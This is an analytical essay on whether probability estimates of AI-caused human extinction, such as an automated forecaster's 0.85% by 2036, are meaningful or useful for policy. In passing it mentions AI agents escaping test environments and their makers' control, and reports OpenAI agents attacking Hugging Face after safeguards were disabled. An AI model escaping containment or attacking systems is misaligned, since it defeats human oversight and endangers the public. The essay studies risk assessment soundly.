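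On the *degree-of-belief* reading, the only one that fits an event without precedent, a probability measures how strongly someone expects an event, given what they know. A person who accepts 0.85% should expect AI to end humanity by September 2036 about as strongly as they would expect to draw the only red ball from a bag of 118 balls. Someone else can look at the same evidence and arrive at 10% without making a counting error.

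Degrees of belief still have to follow the rules of probability. Anyone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.85% must put the chance that at least a tenth of humanity dies at 0.85% or higher. We can use such rules to identify forecasters who contradict themselves, but not to choose between two whose estimates are consistent.

Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks a single probability leaves out too much. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) uses an unusual die to separate randomness from ignorance. Someone has seen three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank. One of the three seen sides has a star, so 1/3 is a reasonable estimate of the probability of rolling one. But only one of all six sides is known to have a star, so the evidence in favour is 1/6, which Lohn calls *Belief*. The three unseen sides could also have stars,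 so the *Plausibility* is 4/6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility is ignorance, and it would disappear if the person saw the other three sides.

Lohn suggests asking experts for three numbers that add up to 100%: their certainty that a catastrophe will happen, their certainty that it won't, and their ignorance. In his examples, the ordinary probability is the first number divided by the sum of the first two. Two very different forecasters could therefore both report 0.85%:

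| | Certain it will happen | Certain it won't | Ignorance | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-informed forecaster | 0.85% | 99.15% | 0% | 0.85% |
| Mostly ignorant forecaster | 0.085% | 9.915% | 90% | About 90% |

The well-informed forecaster has almost ruled out extinction, while the other hardly knows anything about it. This difference is well worth knowing, and finding it out takes only two extra questions. But a government deciding whether to pay for a precaution can't do much with a range of 0.085% to 90%. It has to decide how much weight to give the ignorance, which more or less reduces the range to a single number again.

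Lohn also hopes that clearer terms would explain some of the 250-fold gap between the sceptics and the concerned group in the 2023 project on AI risk. But terminology probably explains little of it, because the two groups understood each other's arguments well.

### "A hunch with a percent sign"

The bluntest objection is that no data support these numbers. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and contrasts it with the chance of rain, which is based on physics and long records, and the risk of dying in a plane crash, which is based on a century of flights. She thinks surveys don't help, because averaging baseless numbers gives another baseless number. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) similarly writes that the figure of more than 10% from Anthropic's Evan Hubinger seems "plucked out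 of thin air".

There is no observed frequency to base the estimate on, but that doesn't make the probability zero, and the claim that AI won't end humanity within ten years has no more data behind it than 0.85% does. There is evidence about parts of the question, such as how quickly AI's abilities are growing and how often agents get out of test environments. This evidence constrains the answer only loosely, which is a good reason to give a wide range.

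Shendruk's point about averages is half right, because averaging can't remove mistakes that everybody shares. Her observation that religions have wrongly predicted the end for thousands of years is less convincing, because anyone alive to check that record would find that every prediction had failed, however large the danger had been.

She also complains that readers have to trust a famous expert's number on reputation, because there is no method to inspect. Her complaint applies to Hubinger's post. An automated forecaster could answer it by publishing its sources and reasoning, as FutureSearch did with its forecast about colds.

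### An event without a definition

The economist Tim Harford (2026) has a different complaint in *The problem with P(doom)*, that most p(doom) figures are hard to test. He recalls that the psychologist Philip Tetlock made expert predictions testable by tying each forecast to something measurable, setting a deadline, and waiting. Most p(doom) figures have neither a measurable outcome nor a deadline, and Harford notes that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is that everyone will die.

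A ten-year forecast of extinction is much more clearly defined and dated than most forecasts. Harford also sees an advantage in the AIRO dashboard, the weekly set of AI forecasts that Tetlock is helping with, because it covers smaller disasters that people can observe and learn from, though they may not learn much about extinction. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, points out that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a good trend. Such a trend would also describe current AI, while people are worried about future systems.

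Harford's deeper objection is that even an accurate number can be useless. He retells a story about a large mainframe maker whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. The forecast might have been perfect, but the planners had not thought about whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles.

The same 0.85% could easily come from different dangers, which would call for different precautions. If nearly all of the risk came from engineered diseases, the obvious precaution would be checks on laboratories that make DNA to order. If it came from AI agents escaping their makers' control, those checks would do much less, and secure computers would matter more. A forecast that gave a probability for each route to extinction would be far more useful than one that gave only the total.

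### Gut feelings

Geoffrey Hinton, whose 10% to 20% is among the most quoted estimates, doesn't claim to have calculated it. According to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), an interviewer asked him whether he put the risk of catastrophe at about 20% over 20 years. He answered, "More or less", and added that "these numbers are all just gut feelings". In September 2026 he told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable", but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", as Harford reports.

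Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has criticized Hinton's figure for this weakness. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, reports that Huang called it "not grounded on science" and said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Hinton has indeed made bad predictions. In 2016 he said that AI would largely replace radiologists within five years, and he later admitted he was wrong by a factor of about three.

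His gut estimates of extinction risk have been fairly consistent, however. If the yearly risk is constant, a 20% risk over 20 years comes to 10.6% over ten, very close to the 10% he called reasonable a year later. This consistency suggests that he has a stable opinion, but it doesn't make his guess accurate.

Hinton replied to Huang that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. The comparison works just as well at 0.85%, since few people would accept odds of 1 in 118 either. But it works because a passenger loses very little by staying off a bus. Forgoing AI would mean giving up a lot, and people disagree about whether to do it. The comparison shows that a guess can justify caution, but not how much.

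Hinton also told the BBC that it would be silly to put the chance at only 1%, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese-language report *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026). On its face, that makes The Independent's 0.85% silly as well. It also seems to conflict with his view that nobody can estimate the risk, since ruling out 1% requires some estimate.

The best defence of Hinton's position is that a 0.85% estimate implies 99.15% confidence in survival, which is a lot for something nobody understands. The best reply is that not understanding a risk doesn't make its probability close to 50%. Most specific disasters with a specific deadline don't happen, so someone who knows very little about AI can still reasonably start with a low estimate. In another interview, reported by Fortune, Hinton said the chance of AI taking control was "very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%". That is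 compatible with 0.85%, because AI could take control without killing everyone, or could take control after 2036.

### Whether governments can use such numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most thorough case against these forecasts in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They don't object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, only to governments acting on the results. They argue that a state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways.

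One way to estimate a probability is to count similar cases in the past. For car insurance, choosing a different group of drivers might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For extinction caused by AI, they think no past case is similar enough to be useful.

Another way to estimate a probability is to calculate it from a theory. This works for asteroids, because astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones. AI risk depends on inventions and politics, and nobody has equations for those.

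That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, the 75th-percentile estimate among AI experts was at least 100 times the 25th-percentile estimate among superforecasters. Track records can't settle who is right, since by the essay's calculation it would take around a hundred million forecasts to expose someone who never gave a probability below 1%. The essay suggests that most estimates are too high, because people who believe in AI's power are more likely to work on it. It recommends trusting superforecasters over AI experts, but that advice now looks weaker because the experts later proved more accurate on the tournament's questions about AI progress.

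Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues in a reply, *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), that people who refuse to give probabilities still make forecasts, but in vaguer words. When a former CIA analyst asked 23 NATO officers what phrases such as "almost certainly" meant as percentages, their answers varied a great deal. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help "even if the risk is negligible" and work across a range of estimates, and they think that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. Hickman asks what range they mean and how much the risk would increase.

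She also points to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In the winter before it, newspapers published confident predictions that it wouldn't happen, while the Metaculus crowd's estimate rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion. Here a number summarised confusing news better than words did, but the forecasters had many past invasions to compare with and had to look only about a year ahead.

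Hickman's best argument, which she makes unintentionally, is that putting numbers on a risk lets others find mistakes in the reasoning. She imagines a person who puts the extinction risk from AI at one in a million and the chance of a hugely disruptive AI-assisted cyberattack at 1%. If the attack happens, the person raises their estimate of the extinction risk to one in a thousand. These estimates are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of the attack multiplied by one in a thousand is 1 in 100,000, which is ten times the person's original total. To be consistent, they could raise their estimate to at most 1 in 10,000. Nobody could have found this mistake if the person had gone from "negligible" to "rather worrying".

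One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that the uncertainty applies to both sides. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions would make it worse. Their test for a good policy, that it helps even when the risk is negligible, is also stricter than it sounds. Such a policy must bring some other benefit, so the test excludes anything that *only* lowers the risk, just as it would exclude fire extinguishers if a household applied it to fire.

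Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a 0.85% estimate from a piece of software is no basis for banning anything, particularly if nobody can explain where the number came from. But their argument doesn't justify acting as if the risk were zero. A government that ignores the subject is in effect assuming the risk is very low, without defending that assumption.

### The second digit

Linear interpolation from the 2022 tournament gave 0.009% for the superforecasters and 0.33% for the AI experts over the same ten years, and Hubinger gives more than 10%. With defensible estimates more than a thousandfold apart, the 5 in "0.85%" carries no information about the world. No known method can distinguish a 0.85% chance of human extinction from a 0.8% or 0.9% chance. Writing the estimate as "1 in 118" adds a third digit, which makes the unsupported precision worse.

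The extra digits probably come from arithmetic, such as averaging several drafts. They are harmless in a working file, where someone might repeat the calculation or track small changes, but readers tend to take them as a sign of accuracy. A better summary would be "around 1%, and quite possibly ten times higher or lower."

Even the first digit depends on whether the forecaster reports a median or a mean. Suppose 0.85% is the median, and the forecaster is 95% sure that the best-informed answer lies within a factor of ten of it, with the logarithms of the possible answers following a bell curve. The mean is then about 1.7%, twice the median, because the values above the median are much further from it than the values below. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, warns for this reason that "means are misleading" when inputs span several orders of magnitude. Bates's best estimate for a catastrophe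 caused by out-of-control AI is 1.6%, in a contest whose organisers treated 7% to 35% as a plausible range.

Small changes in these estimates also deserve suspicion. AIRO's forecast for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 was 6% when the dashboard launched in September, but Harford's column gives it as less than 5%. If that reflects a weekly update, the estimate fell by at least a sixth within weeks, and it would be hard to identify an event in that time that reduced the risk by that much.

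### Seventy million expected deaths

Imprecise numbers can still matter a great deal to a decision. The usual way to combine a probability with the size of a loss is to multiply them, which gives the *expected loss*. For 0.85% and a world population of about 8.2 billion, that is

0.0085 × 8,200,000,000 ≈ 70 million lives

or roughly the population of the United Kingdom. Nobody is predicting 70 million deaths. AI either ends humanity by 2036 or it doesn't, and 70 million is the average over those two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. It leaves out catastrophes that kill fewer people.

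The expected loss is large even if the estimate is much too high. If the true probability is ten times lower, the expected loss is still 7 million lives. It falls below one million only if the probability is below 0.012%, about a seventieth of the automated forecaster's 0.85%.

The expected loss rises to about 70 billion lives if we include future generations and assume that, without extinction, they would be a thousand times as numerous as people alive today. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence is reason enough to believe, because the reward is infinite. The reasoning implies that a big enough loss makes extinction everybody's top priority, and that it hardly matters whether the probability is 1% or one in a billion.

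That objection is fair against arguments that depend on astronomical numbers of future people, but it has less force here, because 1 in 118 is not a tiny chance and the 70 million people are all alive now. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a 1% risk to billions of people would justify drastic measures, which is why they dispute the 1% estimate.

A more practical limitation is that expected loss doesn't measure how much any precaution would help. A precaution that removed a hundredth of the risk would save about 700,000 lives on average, but we can't tell from the forecast which precautions would do that. The forecast also already takes into account the precautions the forecaster expects people to take. Another reader of the essay gave the example of an asteroid that everyone is sure engineers will deflect. The chance of an impact is close to 0%, but that is no reason to cancel the deflection.

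### A comparison with a safety limit

British regulators publish figures for how much risk a hazardous industry may impose on people. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which oversees workplace safety, sets out its approach in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* explains that HSE developed this approach from earlier rules for nuclear power stations.

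For a member of the public, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues describe a risk between those limits as tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable. The consultancy Risktec lists the same two limits as generally accepted internationally, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives them for the British nuclear industry.

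Spread evenly over ten years, 0.85% is about 1 in 1,170 a year.

| Estimate of extinction within ten years | Average yearly risk | Compared with 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 (0.009%) | 1 in 110,000 | About a tenth |
| AI experts, 2022 (0.33%) | 1 in 3,000 | 3 times |
| Automated forecaster (0.85%) | 1 in 1,170 | 8.5 times |
| Hubinger (10% as a minimum) | 1 in 95 | 105 times |

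The risk would meet the limit only if the automated forecast overstated it by a factor of more than eight. Even the superforecasters' figure is about nine times the broadly acceptable level, so a factory with that risk would have to keep looking for practicable improvements. Aviation is stricter. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, failures that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The automated forecast works out to about one in ten million per hour, roughly a hundred times the aviation limit.

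These comparisons are suggestive but have several weak points. HSE's limit is for *individual* risk, the yearly chance that a particular person dies. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) distinguishes this from *societal* risk, the chance of a single event with many deaths. If everyone on Earth separately faced a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, about 820,000 people would die each year and humanity would survive. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of everyone dying at once has the same expected number of deaths in the first year but is surely worse, so a limit for extinction risk should be much lower.

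The 0.85% estimate also lacks the kind of evidence that engineers can use to support a risk figure for a chemical plant. They have records of how often its valves and pumps fail, but there are no such records for AI extinction. A regulator would be unlikely to close a plant because of a software-generated guess of 0.85%.

Another weakness is that 1 in 1,170 is a yearly average. If the risk rises steadily from zero, the first year is just inside the limit, but the second, at about 1 in 3,900, is well outside it. The result also depends on how the risk is divided among companies. If five companies contributed equally, each would impose a risk of about 1 in 5,900 a year and break the limit. If twenty did, each would comply, although the total risk to the public would be the same.

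Nobody has set an equivalent limit for AI. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that no major jurisdiction has decided on acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI systems. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which call for extra safeguards once a model can do certain dangerous things. These thresholds don't require estimating a probability, but somebody still has to decide which capabilities are too dangerous, and that is hard without some idea of how likely they are to cause a disaster. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that subjective probabilities could help where experts can't agree on the likelihood.

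### When 0.85% and 10% lead to the same choice

Suppose a precaution costs *C* and removes a share *f* of the risk of losing *L*. It is worth having if the probability *p* of the disaster satisfies

*p* > *C* / (*f* × *L*)

The right-hand side is a threshold. People who believe 0.85% and people who believe 10% should disagree about the precaution only if the threshold lies between those two figures. If it is lower than both, both groups should want the precaution, and if it is higher than both, neither should.

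Many sensible precautions have very low thresholds. Constantin reports that about 400 scientists, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a letter in October 2026 calling for a global organisation that would decide how securely developers must confine models capable of hacking, and would keep a log of escapes. Suppose such a body cost $10 billion over ten years and removed only a thousandth of the risk. At 0.85%, it would save 70,000 lives on average, at about $143,000 each. At 10%, it would save 820,000 lives at about $12,000 each. Rich countries often pay far more than either amount to prevent a death, so both groups should support it. (The cost and the effect are invented.)

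Either probability also leads to the same decision about pensions, the subject of The Irish Times' headline. Even at 10%, a saver has a 90% chance of still being alive in a world that uses money, and should keep paying in.

The case for a long worldwide pause in AI development, by contrast, depends on the probability. Suppose that a five-year pause would halve the ten-year risk but also delay medical advances that would have prevented a fifth of all deaths in those five years. About 60 million people die each year, or 300 million over five years, so the delay would lead to 60 million deaths. If the risk is 0.85%, the pause would save 35 million lives on average, fewer than the delay would lose. If the risk is 10%, it would save 410 million on average, far more than the delay would lose.

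The threshold in this example is about 1.5%, less than twice the automated forecaster's figure. Somebody who treats 0.85% as exact should oppose the pause, but if it is the middle of a range that extends a factor of ten each way, the figure to use is the mean of about 1.7%, which narrowly favours the pause. A forecast this imprecise can therefore support cheap precautions with some confidence, but it can't settle whether to take expensive ones such as a pause, which is the question people most want answered. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for a pause, and doubts about whether it would halve the risk would weaken it.

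### Extinction and present harms

Focusing on extinction may also distract from other dangers. Ball cites Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert at University College London, who argues that talk of existential threats may create a convenient smokescreen for real dangers, whether or not anyone intends it. Ball's examples include fraud, child abuse images, copyright breaches and deepfakes that undermine elections. Shendruk points to the AI Incident Database, which has collected more than 1,600 cases of harm or near harm, and asks who profits while the public worries about the end of the world. Harford adds older dangers that get less attention, such as nuclear war and pandemics.

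Ball thinks the language of extinction also shifts blame. News reports said the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had "gone rogue". Ball quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who says the engineers had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left a route to the internet. On that account, the company failed at security, and saying the agents had gone rogue makes the failure sound like a natural disaster.

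Davila Montenegro replies that protecting people today and investigating severe future risks are "compatible responsibilities". He thinks a credible way for AI to cause severe harm can justify precautions before anyone has a precise probability, as long as people also test whether those precautions work.

Whether one concern crowds out the other depends on what people would otherwise have paid attention to, which neither Ball nor Shendruk measures. A growing list of incidents shows that AI is doing more harm, but not that governments fail to prevent it because of debates about extinction. The Hugging Face attack suggests that the two concerns can support each other. Mitchell's diagnosis implies a need for better security and a company that answers for its mistakes, and people worried about fraud would welcome both as much as people worried about extinction.

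Efforts to address AI's present harms and efforts to reduce extinction risk compete for scarce resources such as parliamentary time. A legislature that can pass only one AI law this year may have to choose between compensating victims of deepfake fraud and licensing the largest training runs. The 0.85% is relevant to that choice, but so is how much each law would achieve, and an ambitious law that doesn't work could easily be worse than a modest, effective one.
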